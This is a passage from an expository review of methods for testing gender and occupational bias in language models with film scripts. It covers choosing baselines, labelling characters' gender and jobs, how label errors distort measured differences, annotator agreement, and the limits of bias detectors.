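| Patients of actions in the same scripts | 33.7% | Martinez and colleagues |

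The shares exclude characters whose gender is unknown or neutral. All four studies inferred gender at least partly from names, which introduces errors.

### Jobs in the dialogue

Baruah, Somandepalli and Narayanan (2021), in *Representation of Professions in Entertainment Media*, searched for mentions of jobs in 135,998 English subtitle files from OpenSubtitles, covering films and television from 1950 to 2017. They started with the 6,520 job titles in the official US classification of occupations. Because people on screen rarely use titles like "Television News Video Editor", the researchers shortened the long ones and looked up synonyms in WordNet, a database that lists the different meanings of English words. After removing by hand the meanings that were not jobs, they had 10,952 titles.

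A job title does not always refer to a job, as in "peach cobbler". To filter out such cases, one program identified the meaning of each word in its sentence, and another identified names of people and organisations. In a check of 200 mentions, 94% of those the method kept referred to jobs, but it missed 22% of the genuine ones. The final collection has about 3.7 million mentions of 4,073 professions.

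Of 23 broad groups of occupations, only three became more frequent over time: computing and mathematics, the sciences, and a group that combines arts, sport and media. Sixteen declined, including military, construction and office jobs, and four showed no clear trend. Jobs within the same group sometimes moved in opposite directions, as when "doctor" became less frequent while "cardiologist" and "neurologist" became more frequent.

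Some job titles also reveal gender. Mentions of waitresses rose while mentions of waiters fell, and mentions of congresswomen grew faster than those of congressmen. "Policeman" declined but remained far more common than "policewoman". Gender-neutral terms such as "flight attendant" also spread. Job titles therefore provide different clues about gender in scripts from different decades. A researcher can more easily leave a character's gender open with "flight attendant" than with "stewardess".

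To measure sentiment, Baruah and colleagues had two online workers judge whether each of 15,000 mentions was positive, negative or neutral towards the person with the job. They kept the 9,613 mentions on which the workers agreed and trained a version of BERT on most of them. The model was right about 88% of the time on jobs it did not see in training. Accuracy on the full collection is probably lower, because the test left out every mention that people found hard to judge.

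Every broad occupational group had more positive than negative mentions, with engineering and architecture portrayed most favourably and sales least. More than four-fifths of the non-neutral mentions of singers, musicians and dancers were positive, while more than half of those of police were negative. Over time, attitudes towards doctors and lawyers became more negative, and those towards therapists, detectives and astronauts became more positive. A model that has learned from films may therefore show occupational bias of the kind Hale shows towards nurses, speaking of police and musicians differently even when it treats women and men in each job alike.

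Baruah and colleagues also compared the mentions with US employment from 1999 to 2017. For 14 of 22 occupational groups, mentions tended to rise and fall with the group's share of employment. For the other eight, the relationship was negative, significantly so for healthcare practitioners and for community and social service workers. The researchers conclude that the media mirror society.

The evidence that jobs on screen follow employment trends is weak. If each group's result were equally likely to be positive or negative, 14 or more would be positive about 14% of the time. The comparison also covers only trends, so a job could be far too common on screen throughout the period and still match its employment trend perfectly. The subtitles include films from many countries, while the employment figures are American.

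The most important limit of subtitle counts for testing gender bias is that they record mentions of jobs, not the characters who hold them. The subtitles of the hospital scene mention nurses once and never mention surgeons, although a nurse and a surgeon both speak in it. If someone shouts "Call a doctor!", the count goes up by one doctor even if no doctor is on screen.

### Which gender holds which job

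Cast lists come closer to counting the people who hold each job. Ibrahim, Rahwan and colleagues (2026), in *On-Screen Inertia*, collected the credits of 76,815 American films from 1900 to 2024. Credits often identify minor characters only by job, such as "Nurse", "Detective" or "Waiter", and the researchers matched these descriptions to a US database of occupations. They guessed the actors' gender from their names.

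Women appeared disproportionately in healthcare, cleaning and education, and men in construction, transport and protective services such as the police. Ibrahim and colleagues compared the ten most common fields before and after 2000. The average deviation from the baseline shrank from 23.3 to 17.5 percentage points, but the fields' ranking from most male to most female hardly changed. The method mainly describes background characters, since a leading character who is a surgeon is usually credited by name rather than by occupation. Background characters may have only a line or two, so a dialogue corpus could show a different pattern.

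For these scores, Ibrahim and colleagues compared women's share of the film roles in each field with their share of all film roles that had a recognisable job. They did not use real employment as the baseline because they could not find consistent figures for the whole period. The scores therefore do not reflect the general shortage of women in these roles. If women held 30% of all such roles and 40% of those in healthcare, they would count as over-represented in healthcare, even though most of the healthcare workers on screen would be men.

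Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, cite an analysis of films from several countries in which women were 15.7% of doctors, 9.5% of political officials and 5.9% of professors, but 77.8% of nurses. A researcher looking for female professors in film scripts will therefore find few, and those may come from a handful of films with their own plots and styles.

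### How the baseline decides the verdict

Suppose women are 20% of the surgeons in a collection of films and 40% of the surgeons in the real workforce. A researcher gives a model 100 scenes that each mention a surgeon of unstated gender, and the model makes 30 of the surgeons women. That is ten percentage points below the workforce share, which suggests that the model needs correcting, but ten points above the share in the films, which suggests that it has reduced the bias of its source.

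The conclusion also depends on the number of scenes. With 100 independent scenes, the standard error of the model's share is about 4.6 points, so a ten-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With 40 scenes, the standard error would be about 7.2 points, and the model's true share could plausibly match either baseline.

A baseline drawn from films can count either characters or lines, and the results may differ. If female surgeons have smaller parts than male ones, women might be 20% of the surgeons but speak only 10% of the surgeons' lines. The share of characters suits a test of a model that invents characters, while the share of lines better describes the dialogue a model would read in training. A workforce baseline must specify a country and a date. A script from 1985 may reflect the hospitals of its time fairly accurately and still look biased beside current employment figures.

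Results can fall between baselines. When Kazemi and colleagues had models write scripts and other media, 66% of the main characters were male, compared with about 75% in film and television and 44% in the models' direct answers about who does each job. Kazemi and colleagues argue that no measurement can settle which target is right. A model that matches what people in a country currently believe about jobs may reproduce patterns those people are trying to change, while one that always produces a balanced cast follows its developers' values. Because the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion about bias, researchers should choose one before they see the model's output and report the raw share so that others can apply a different baseline.

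## Assigning gender and occupation to characters

Every count of women and men in film scripts depends on how a person or program labeled the characters. Screenplays rarely list their characters' genders and jobs, so researchers infer them from names, pronouns, cast lists, job titles or the plot. Each clue fails for certain kinds of characters, and the resulting errors can shrink or enlarge the differences that a bias test measures.

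### Lists of names and gendered words

The simplest way to label gender is to look up each character's name in a list. *POWERTRANSFORMER* (2020) describes a language model that rewrites sentences to make a character seem more or less decisive. For example, "Ana strutted" implies more agency than "Ana wandered". To try the model on films, the researchers had to find the female characters in 767 scripts from ScriptBase. A program extracted the characters' names and looked them up in a list of strongly gendered names such as "Sarah" and "William". For unnamed characters such as "the doorman", it used a list of gendered words, including "waitress" and "policeman".

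The program labelled 68% of the corpus's 16,763 characters as men and 32% as women. It could not infer a gender for 2,597 characters, roughly one in seven. On average, women appeared in 27 sentences of the action lines and men in 34.

In the hospital scene, this method would label Tom as a man but probably find no gender for Dr. Hale, because Hale is a surname and doctors can be women or men. The data would then include the male nurse but not the female surgeon. Other surnames produce a wrong label, such as JAMES for a female detective. Minor characters named only by their job get a label only if English has a gendered word for it, so WAITRESS is labeled and GUARD is not.

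The researchers then rewrote only the sentences about characters labelled as women. In the original scripts, men had more high-agency verbs, with a regression coefficient of 1.2. After the rewriting, the coefficient was −62.6, which is so extreme that the verbs must nearly reveal which characters the program had labelled as women. The evaluation used the same labels as the rewriting, so it could not detect labelling errors. If the program had labelled a man as a woman, giving him more high-agency verbs would have counted as a success.

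### Name-guessing software

Programs that guess gender from names use much larger lists and often estimate how certain each guess is. Khan and colleagues used gender-guesser, a free program with about 45,000 names. Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018), in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, tested it on researchers whose gender other people had looked up by hand. Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026), in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, tested three online services on marathon runners who had stated their own gender.

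| Tool | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women | No answer | People tested | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gender-guesser | 2.8% | 1.7% | 20.1% | 5,779 researchers | Santamaría and Mihaljević |
| NamSor | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0% | 11,999 runners | Sebo and colleagues |
| genderize.io | 9.4% | 6.3% | 0.1% | 11,999 runners | Sebo and colleagues |
| Gender API | 12.1% | 4.7% | 0.3% | 11,999 runners | Sebo and colleagues |

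The two tests used different groups of people, so the table does not show that gender-guesser is more accurate than the online services. All these tools are much worse with Asian names. Gender-guesser gave a wrong answer or none for 52% of Asian names, compared with 7.5% of European ones. For NamSor, the best service in the newer test, the figures were 12.8% for runners from Asia and 0.4% for those from Europe. One reason is that different Chinese names can be spelled the same way in Latin letters.

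Researchers can discard every guess that a service doesn't rate as nearly certain, but this leaves many characters without a label. When Sebo and colleagues required at least 90% confidence from NamSor, the error rate among labelled names fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but the share of all names with a wrong label or no label rose from 4.8% to 21.7%.

Many speakers in screenplays have a role name, such as GUARD or DRIVER, instead of a first name. Santamaría and Mihaljević found that genderize.io assigned a gender even to words such as "with" and "I", which had entered its data from social media profiles. It might do the same for role names, so researchers should remove them before using such a service.

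Language models can also guess gender from a name, with similar weaknesses. In *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (2024), most of the models tested correctly labelled over 80% of male and female names but under 40% of gender-neutral ones. Adding the person's year of birth did not improve overall accuracy. Those models are now old, but even a newer one cannot tell from the name alone whether a character called Taylor is a woman.

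### Cast lists and databases

When a script gives only a character's surname, such as Dr. Hale, the character's gender can be taken from the actor named in the cast list. Chi and colleagues used this method for their lead characters and counted 484 men and 250 women. They call it imperfect but good enough for comparing large groups. The method is less suitable for animation, where women often voice boys.

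The method also requires matching the script to the finished film. Vincent, Dowek and colleagues (2023), in *Reference-less Analysis of Context Specificity in Translation with Personalised Language Models*, tried to match every script in the Cornell Movie-Dialogs Corpus to an IMDb entry. Some had no match because the studio had scrapped or rewritten the script, or because characters' names had changed. Minor characters are especially hard to match, which helps explain why Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee could label only about a third of the characters in that corpus.

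Databases can also mislabel gender. *Dramatic Conversation Disentanglement* (2023) took actors' genders from TMDb, a film database that volunteers maintain, and had too many records to check each one. *Computational Analysis of Gender Depiction in the Comedias of Calderón* (2024) offers a way to find such mistakes. It describes a program trained to predict gender from what characters say in the plays of Calderón de la Barca, a 17th-century Spanish dramatist. Several predictions that looked wrong exposed errors in the existing labels. The program also picked out scenes in which female characters disguise themselves as men.

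A program that predicts a character's gender from how they speak is useful for choosing which labels a person should check. Its predictions would be poor labels for a study of how women and men speak, because it would classify a woman who talks like most of the men as a man.

Martinez and colleagues assigned gender using the IMDb cast list where they could, and then names from the US census, pronouns, and a list of 3,000 common words that includes "aunt" and "congresswoman". This labelled 71.6% of about 2.1 million references to characters. In a check of 400 names, 91% of the female labels and 91% of the male labels were correct, but the method found only 67% of the women and 63% of the men.

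### Human readers and language models

A person reading the script can use all these clues together. In the hospital scene, the action line "TOM, 30s, a nurse, runs up to her" shows that Hale is a woman, but a program can use this clue only if it works out that "her" refers to Hale. Baruah, Nallan Chakravarthula and Narayanan (2021), in *Annotation and Evaluation of Coreference Resolution in Screenplays*, point out that scripts refer to the same character by different names, pronouns and descriptions, which are hard to connect because scripts are long. Hand labelling avoids most such errors but is slow, so researchers often reserve it for main characters or for checking a program's labels.

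Language models can now do some of this reading. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) used Flan-T5, an older Google model, to label the gender of the people in 9,600 generated narratives. The researchers had specified each person's gender in advance. The label was whichever answer the model considered most probable out of "male", "female" and "none". It matched the specified gender in 90.5% of cases, was "none" in 4.0% and was the other gender in 5.5%. Some mismatches may have occurred because the model that wrote the narratives ignored the specified gender.

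Counting gendered pronouns would not have worked for 15.9% of these narratives, which were in the first person and contained none. Film dialogue has the same problem, since characters mostly call themselves "I".

*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of stories that people wrote with AI suggestions, used Meta's Llama 3 70B to label characters such as doctors. It counted a doctor as "fem-coded" only if the model gave that label a probability above 0.8. The term refers to cues in the text, such as "she", not gender itself. The model consistently assigned some traits too often, so the researchers corrected its labels partly by hand.

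Most of these methods have no label for non-binary characters. *POWERTRANSFORMER* uses only two genders, as do Khan and colleagues. *When Stereotypes GTG* left out other labels after finding no explicitly non-binary characters in a small sample. Martinez and colleagues have a neutral category, but it also includes "we" and plural "they", so a non-binary character whom the script calls "they" would be put in the same category as a group of people.

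### Finding a character's job

Scripts, like film credits, often name minor characters only by their job. A program can find these job titles easily, but they can be ambiguous or wrong. "DR." could refer to a surgeon, a dentist or a historian, and a character called COWBOY may work in an office.

Action lines are a precise source for characters' occupations because writers usually describe characters when they first appear, as in "DR. HALE, 50s, a surgeon". A program must match each description to the right character and ignore any job that doesn't belong to someone in the scene. Plot summaries briefly state the main characters' jobs, but often omit those that don't affect the story.

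Vincent and colleagues produced Cornell-rich, the most detailed set of hand-made records for the Cornell corpus. Two specialists in dubbing and subtitling recorded characters' professions, age groups, religions and personalities, mostly from Wikipedia and fan-written pages. Vincent and colleagues kept the corpus's existing gender labels. The records cover 863 characters, who make up 9.5% of the speakers but speak 44.6% of the lines. In 19.8% of exchanges, both speakers have a record.

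The jobs vary widely, and even the most common, "High School Student", accounts for only about 3% of the corpus. A researcher comparing women and men in the same job will therefore find few of each.

The published sample record also seems to contain a mistake. It describes Galvin, a Boston attorney who appears to be the hero of the 1982 American film *The Verdict*, but the film details belong to a 1974 French and Italian film about a French judge. People provided the character information, while an automatic search provided the film information and probably picked a film with a similar title. An error like this would lead a researcher to compare Galvin with the French workforce of 1974.

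The records also show that a character's job affects the dialogue. Giving a language model the speaker's profession reduced its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by about 5–6%. Age group, religion and country of origin each reduced it by only 1–2%. The model without this information was smaller, so some of each improvement may come from size, but that does not explain why profession helped more. If a swap test changes only the speaker's name, from NURSE to SURGEON, the lines may therefore still sound like a nurse's.

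Baruah and Narayanan, in *Character Attribute Extraction from Movie Scripts Using LLMs*, tested whether a language model could extract character attributes automatically. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, a passage from a script and asked for one attribute of a named character. Trained raters judged the answers. For profession, the model was right in 44.7% of cases with instructions alone, 73.9% when the prompt included examples, and 65.2% when it was asked to explain its reasoning. It sometimes found no answer, or described another character or a different attribute.

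Only 47 of the cases concerned professions, so the margin of error for the best result is about 13 percentage points. The task was also easier than labelling a whole script, because another model had already selected passages that seemed to contain the answer. Current models would probably do better, but researchers still need to check them on the scripts they plan to use.

Newer systems differ in how much guessing they allow. *Actor's Note* (2026), a tool that helps actors prepare for a role, instructs its model to give a character's occupation only "if stated" and to avoid inferences the script does not support. *CAM* (2026), a system that answers questions about videos, instructs its model to identify attributes revealed in the dialogue, including role or profession. The model rates its confidence in each attribute from 0 to 100 and keeps those rated at least 50. *CAM* will probably label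 more characters, but a rating of 50 does not mean the model is right half the time. The model may also rely on stereotypes, such as by assuming that a woman who comforts a patient is a nurse.

### Characters who change, hide or combine jobs

A single occupation label for a character throughout a film is often too simple, because the character's profession can change during the story. Baruah and Narayanan mention Michael Corleone in *The Godfather*, who starts as a war veteran avoiding the family's criminal business and ends as its boss. They attach each answer about profession to a passage, which prevents a researcher from labelling Michael's early lines as those of a crime boss.

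A character in disguise needs two labels, one actual and one apparent. If a detective poses as a nurse for one scene, a study of who holds which job on screen should count her as a detective. But a test of how a conversational model treats nurses should label her a nurse if the model is given only that scene, because nothing in its input shows that she isn't one.

A character with several jobs, such as a waiter who also writes novels, could have all of them in his record, but each scene should be labeled only with the job relevant to it. Otherwise, his arguments with restaurant customers would count as evidence about novelists.

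### How label errors change a measured difference

Suppose a conversational model gives hostile replies to 20% of women's lines and 10% of men's. If some male characters are labelled as women, they lower the measured rate for women. Female characters labelled as men raise the measured rate for men, so the measured difference is smaller than the true difference of ten percentage points.

Let W and M be the true averages for women and men, a the share of men among the characters labelled as women, and b the share of women among those labelled as men. The averages for the labelled groups are then

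labelled women: (1 − a)W + aM

labelled men: bW + (1 − b)M

Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured difference = (1 − a − b)(W − M)

The values of a and b depend on the gender balance of the cast as well as the error rate. With the proportions in *POWERTRANSFORMER*, 1,000 characters would include 680 men and 320 women. If 10% of each get the wrong label, the group labelled as women has 288 women and 68 men, so a is 68/356, or about 19%. The group labelled as men has 612 men and 32 women, so b is 32/644, or about 5%. The measured difference is then about 76% of the true one, so a true difference of ten points would be measured as about 7.6.

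The same errors make the cast look more balanced by raising the apparent share of women to 35.6%. If the 32% in *POWERTRANSFORMER* already included such errors, the true share of women would be 27.5%, and measured differences between women and men would shrink to about 73% of their true size.

If Gender API made errors at the same rates as in the marathon test, a cast with 32% women would appear to have 31%, because the number of women mislabelled as men would almost equal the number of men mislabelled as women. Measured differences between women and men would still shrink to about 84% of their true size. A realistic overall share of women therefore does not prove that the individual labels are right.

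Mislabelling characters' gender shrinks the measured difference between male and female characters if the mislabelled characters are typical of their gender. Only in that case can researchers correct for the errors by dividing the measured difference by (1 − a − b), where a is the share of characters labelled female who are male, and b is the share of characters labelled male who are female. If the errors follow a stereotype, the measured difference can be larger than the true one.

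If 60 of 100 women are nurses and 40 are surgeons, and 100 men have the opposite proportions, the share of nurses is 20 points higher among the women. A program might label a quarter of the female surgeons as men and a quarter of the male nurses as women, because it associates those jobs with the other gender. The group labelled as women would then have 70 nurses and 30 surgeons, and the group labelled as men would have 30 nurses and 70 surgeons. The measured difference would double to 40 points, although only 10% of each gender had the wrong label. Random errors at the same rate would instead shrink the difference to 16 points.

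Language models can mislabel a character's gender when they infer it from the character's job or behaviour. A test that uses these labels may then reflect the labelling model's stereotypes as well as the tested model's.

Missing labels can have a similar effect. If scripts use surnames mainly for characters at work, a program that recognises only first names will leave many professional women unlabelled while labelling more of the wives and girlfriends. Checking the accuracy of the labels it did assign would not reveal this.

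A hand check should therefore include unlabelled characters and report errors separately for each combination of gender and job. In the nurse and surgeon example, the labels are 90% accurate overall, but all the errors concern female surgeons and male nurses.

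## Labelling lines of dialogue as biased

Even when a researcher knows every character's gender and job, someone has to decide which lines are prejudiced. Singh and colleagues labelled the dialogue in 35 Hollywood scripts from IMSDb. They built their Hollywood Identity Bias Dataset to train software that could warn film studios about biased dialogue during writing, before it led to a lawsuit or a delayed release. Researchers can also search the dataset for test material, but its annotators agreed less about occupational bias than about almost any other kind. A chat model's skill at detecting biased lines is also a poor measure of its own bias.

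### What the annotators labelled

The scripts contain 49,117 sentences of dialogue, of which 1,181 (2.4%) are labelled as biased. Singh and colleagues also counted speeches, meaning everything a character says in one turn, and treated a speech as biased if at least one of its sentences was. By that count, 976 of 28,534 speeches (3.4%) are biased.

Two annotators labelled the dialogue. Both were middle-aged Asian women with postgraduate degrees in sociology and expertise in American history, culture and politics. For each sentence, they saw a description of the scene, the full speech, and the two speeches before and after it. The researchers also recorded the main characters' ages, jobs, genders, religions and ethnic origins, because the bias in some lines is apparent only if one knows who is speaking. Three experts then checked every label and settled the inconsistencies.

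In the hospital scene, an annotator judging "Nurses don't think" needs at least two speeches of context to see Dr. Hale adopt Tom's diagnosis. The next sentence, "They fetch", would need its own label, although it is prejudiced only because of the sentence before it.

The annotators first marked whether each sentence was sensitive, meaning that it targets an identity group in a way that could cause tension or aggression, and then whether it was a stereotype. Next they marked bias in seven categories: gender, race or ethnicity, religion, age, occupation, LGBTQ, and other biases, including body shaming. They also recorded each line's sentiment and emotion. Singh and colleagues added the sensitivity label late, so some scripts lack it.

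The annotation scheme defines a bias by five elements, written ⟨S, L, T, C, R⟩: the speaker, the listener, the target, the category and the reason. In Hale's line, the speaker is Hale, the listener is Tom, the target is nurses and the category is occupation. The reason might be "nurses are assumed to be fit only for following orders". The annotator has to write down the supposed prejudice so that other people can check it.

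The targets are less precise because the dataset sorts jobs into 18 groups. "Healthcare" includes both doctors and nurses, so an insult to surgeons would have the same target as Hale's insult to nurses. "Services" combines drivers, secretaries and prostitutes. A researcher who wants to compare two jobs in the same group has to go back to the lines or the written reasons.

The annotators also used a questionnaire with four questions about occupation. They labelled a line as occupational bias if the speaker referred to society's perception of a profession, talked about a profession positively or negatively, referred to gendered roles at work, or compared workers by attributes such as pay and skill. This definition is much broader than prejudice. "Surgeons earn more than nurses" would count as biased because it compares pay, even though it is usually true.

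### Lines that are hard to judge

Two lines from the film *Black Panther* show the effect of such a broad rule. T'Challa tells Nakia, "If you were not so stubborn you would make such a great queen." Nakia says, "I would make a great queen because I am so stubborn." The annotators labelled both lines as occupational bias. They said the first reflects a social perception that great queens are flexible, and the second an individual opinion that great queens can be rigid. Singh and colleagues defend the labels by arguing that both lines are opinions about the qualities of a queen.

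The label therefore shows that a character has expressed an opinion about a job, but not which opinion. If a researcher asked a model whether it agreed with the labelled lines, a model that sided with Nakia would reject the common belief about queens but still be scored as biased. Another annotator might also have chosen gender for T'Challa's line, because he is criticising a woman for holding firmly to her views.

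*Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings* (Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2025) presents a later scheme that separates such cases. It defines an anti-stereotype as an overgeneralisation that a society would never expect about a group, such as "Football players are weak". Nakia's remark comes close to one, although she is talking about herself. Shejole and Bhattacharyya found that small language models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, often mistook anti-stereotypes for stereotypes.

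Readers can recognise the bias in other lines only if they know the speaker's job. In *The Godfather Part II*, Senator Geary tells the crime boss Michael Corleone that he will be "more frank than any man in my position" has been before. The annotators labelled this as occupational bias because people assume that politicians are diplomatic. The script identifies the speaker as SENATOR GEARY, but a subtitle file would probably omit his name. Someone who read only this line would have no reason to suspect bias.

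The senator's line may not express prejudice, since he could be using a familiar idea about politicians to emphasise how blunt he is. The target label, "Anti-social", also looks wrong, because it is the dataset's group for gangsters and thieves, while the written reason is about politicians. The annotator may have recorded the listener's occupation by mistake. A count of biased lines by target would include this one as prejudice against criminals.

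In one difficult case, a character called Madison boasts about the size of her breasts. The annotators labelled the line as gender bias because she presents herself as a sexual object. Singh and colleagues chose not to label bias that a scene conveys but no character expresses in dialogue. Their labels also do not show whether a script endorses a prejudice or only depicts it.

### Agreement between annotators

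Two annotators can agree on nearly every line simply because nearly every line is neutral. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of lines on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses the label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

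Suppose two annotators each flag 100 of 10,000 lines as occupational bias, which is close to the actual rate of about 1.1% of speeches in the dataset. If they chose at random, they would both flag about one line and both leave about 9,801 unflagged, so the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 0.9802. With a kappa of 0.47, the observed agreement (p_o) is just under 0.99, and the annotators disagree on about 104 lines. Each has flagged about 52 lines that the other did not, so they share only about 48. Raw agreement is almost 99% even though each annotator left about half of the lines the other flagged unflagged.

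Occupation has a kappa of 0.47, the lowest of the seven categories:

| Category | Biased speeches | Cohen's kappa | F1 of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 443 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Occupation | 314 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Gender | 174 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Religion | 143 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Age | 89 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Other | 68 | 0.49 | not tested |
| LGBTQ | 29 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The figures come from Singh and colleagues. Some speeches belong to more than one category. F1, in the last column, measures how well a program detected each category. The average kappa is 0.64, which the researchers call good agreement, but it falls to 0.58 without the perfect score for LGBTQ, a category with very few speeches.

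Kappa was 0.71 for whether a line was biased at all. This is higher than for gender or occupation, which suggests that the annotators often flagged the same line but put it in different categories. Agreement was lower on stereotypes (0.44) and lowest on sensitivity (0.33). Singh and colleagues suggest that the annotators lacked historical knowledge about some of the communities in the films.

Agreement may also depend on the type of text. In *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection* (Tomar, Murthy and Bhattacharyya, 2025), three people relabelled 5,012 sentences from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the two tests written by online workers. They agreed more on stereotypes than on bias (0.77 and 0.62 on a version of kappa for more than two annotators), whereas in the film scripts stereotypes were harder to agree on. The scores are not strictly comparable, because kappa depends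 partly on how common a label is. Still, a stereotype is probably easier to recognise in a sentence written to contain one than in an argument between two characters.

In Tomar and colleagues' data, "Women don't know how to drive" is labelled a stereotype but not a bias, while "Blacks don't get into nature very much" is labelled both. Hale's "Nurses don't think" has the same form as these sentences, so it is unclear from their labels how hers should be labelled.

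Even careful annotators can disagree, apparently because they have different thresholds for what counts as biased. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments and had three native speakers of each dialect judge whether they were sexist. Kappa was 0.53, almost the same as for gender bias in the film scripts. When annotators saw a comment again in a later session, they repeated their earlier judgement 93% of the time. But one of the three Moroccan annotators labelled 33% of the comments sexist, while another labelled 55% sexist. The experts who checked the film labels gave each line a single final answer, but other experts might have chosen differently.

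### Why rarity makes detection hard

Singh and colleagues used their labels to train BART-large, a language model from 2019, to recognise biased speeches. Because the films supplied so few examples, they first trained it on 16,000 examples from three other datasets. They report precision, the share of flagged speeches that really have the label, and recall, the share of labelled speeches that the program finds. F1 combines the two:

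F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For gender bias, precision, recall and F1 were all 0.73. For occupational bias, precision was 0.59, recall 0.48 and F1 0.53. The lower scores for occupational bias may be partly because only one of the three other datasets supplied examples of it. The low agreement between annotators may also have made the category harder to learn. A shortage of film examples does not explain the difference, since the film dataset has more speeches with occupational bias than with gender bias. The program mostly mistook occupational bias for gender bias, which is understandable because the rule for occupational bias includes remarks about gendered roles at work.

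Telling biased speeches from neutral ones was harder than naming the category. Here BART-large had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.58, while logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.51. BART-large's precision, also averaged over the two classes, was 0.55. Almost all speeches are neutral, so its precision on neutral speeches must have been close to 1. Its precision on biased speeches can therefore only have been about 0.1, which means that roughly nine in ten of the speeches it labelled as biased were neutral.

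When biased lines are rare, a detector with a false-alarm rate that sounds acceptable can still flag mostly neutral lines. If 340 of 10,000 speeches (3.4%) are biased, a detector with 80% sensitivity (recall) finds 272 of them. If it also has 80% specificity, it correctly passes 80% of the 9,660 neutral speeches and wrongly flags the other 1,932. Only 12% of the 2,204 speeches it flags are biased.

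Even fewer of the same detector's flags would be correct for a single category, about 4% for occupational bias and about 2% for gender bias. With a much better detector, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, still only 39% of the speeches flagged for bias of any kind would be biased.

Biased lines were also rare in another set of labelled films. For *How Hateful are Movies?* (2021), online workers labelled 10,688 subtitles as hateful (3%), offensive (13%) or normal (84%). The definition of hateful lines covered attacks on people for attributes such as race, religion or gender, but did not mention occupation. One of the films was *American History X*, a drama about neo-Nazis, so hateful lines are probably rarer in most films.

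False alarms only add to a studio's reading, so a detector may still save work. In the example, an editor could read 2,204 speeches instead of 10,000 and see four-fifths of the biased ones. In a bias test, unchecked false alarms distort the result. If a model's treatment of women and men differs by ten percentage points on biased lines and not at all on neutral ones, the measured difference on the flagged lines would be only 1.2 points.

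A detector also misses some kinds of biased line more than others. Singh and colleagues report on their conference poster that their detector generally missed implicit bias, such as the senator's remark, because it did not use the earlier dialogue or information about the speaker. It also flagged harmless lines that mention an identity, including one in which a character introduces "my white friend, Louis". A test made from its output would contain too many lines with obvious identity words and too few whose bias depends on context.

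### What detection reveals about a chat model

Researchers can now have a chat model do the labelling. CineBias, a set of sentence pairs based on film lines, used ChatGPT for this. The best recent evidence on how well a current model labels bias comes from the Arabic comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra the annotators' definition of sexism and some labelled examples. It had a macro F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for AraBERT, an Arabic model that they had trained on thousands of the comments.

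AraBERT missed some implicit sexism, while most of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were false alarms (71% to 86%, depending on the dialect). Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged and the trained models did not. Of these, 35 were religious advice, mostly about how women should dress or behave, and 22 were neutral discussions of gender roles, money or law. In a film script, GPT-5.6 Terra might flag a couple's calm discussion about which of them should stay at home with the children.

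Across the test sets, GPT-5.6 Terra and the trained models were also wrong more often on comments that had divided the annotators (30–45%) than on those where all three agreed (9–23%). Some of the "errors" on the divided comments are therefore labels that matched one annotator's but not the other two's. Among the Moroccan annotators, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed more often with the two who flagged the most comments.

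These results do not apply directly to films. Bazaid and Zubiaga chose videos about subjects such as marriage and women's work, and 42% of the comments in their dataset are sexist. Most film lines have nothing to do with gender, so they should cause fewer false alarms. But biased lines are also much rarer in films, so false alarms could still outnumber correct flags.

Such a test measures whether a model recognises what annotators call bias, not whether the model's own writing is free of stereotypes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the same models both ways in *Explicit vs. Implicit*. In one task, a model had to fill two blanks in a sentence such as "___ relates to surgeon as ___ relates to nurse", choosing from a shuffled list of words for men and women. The researchers counted an answer as stereotyped if it matched both jobs with the expected gender. In the other, they stated the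 stereotype outright and asked the model to rate its agreement on a five-point scale.

| Model | Stereotyped pairings | Agreed with the stated stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 55% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 95% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 89% | 53% |
| Llama 2 70B | 73% | 0% |

The figures are for gender and occupation, from 200 trials of each task per model. All these models are now old. The tasks are not equally demanding, because a model could answer "neutral" on the rating scale but had to fill both blanks in the pairing task. The researchers also chose jobs that differ in their actual shares of women and men, so some of the pairings reflect the US workforce. Still, assigning one man and one woman to the jobs at random would produce stereotyped pairings half the time. GPT-4o produced them almost every time, but it agreed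 with the stated stereotype in only about a quarter of trials. Similarly, a model could flag Hale's line as biased and still make every surgeon a man when it writes its own scene.

Researchers can use detection tasks to study a model's own bias by comparing its labels across groups. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 chat models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, short biographies that differed only in the person's first name, and asked 39 yes-or-no questions about each. The experiment concerned race, and Törnberg swapped names only within the same gender.

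Eighteen of the 19 models were more likely to call the person aggressive when the name was common among Black Americans. The average difference was 1.2 percentage points, and it was statistically significant for one model. The models favoured minority names when judging whether the person should be hired. All 19 were more likely to recommend people with Arab names than people with White names, by 7.6 percentage points on average, and the difference was significant for 12. Törnberg suggests that developers may have overcorrected a well-known form of discrimination.

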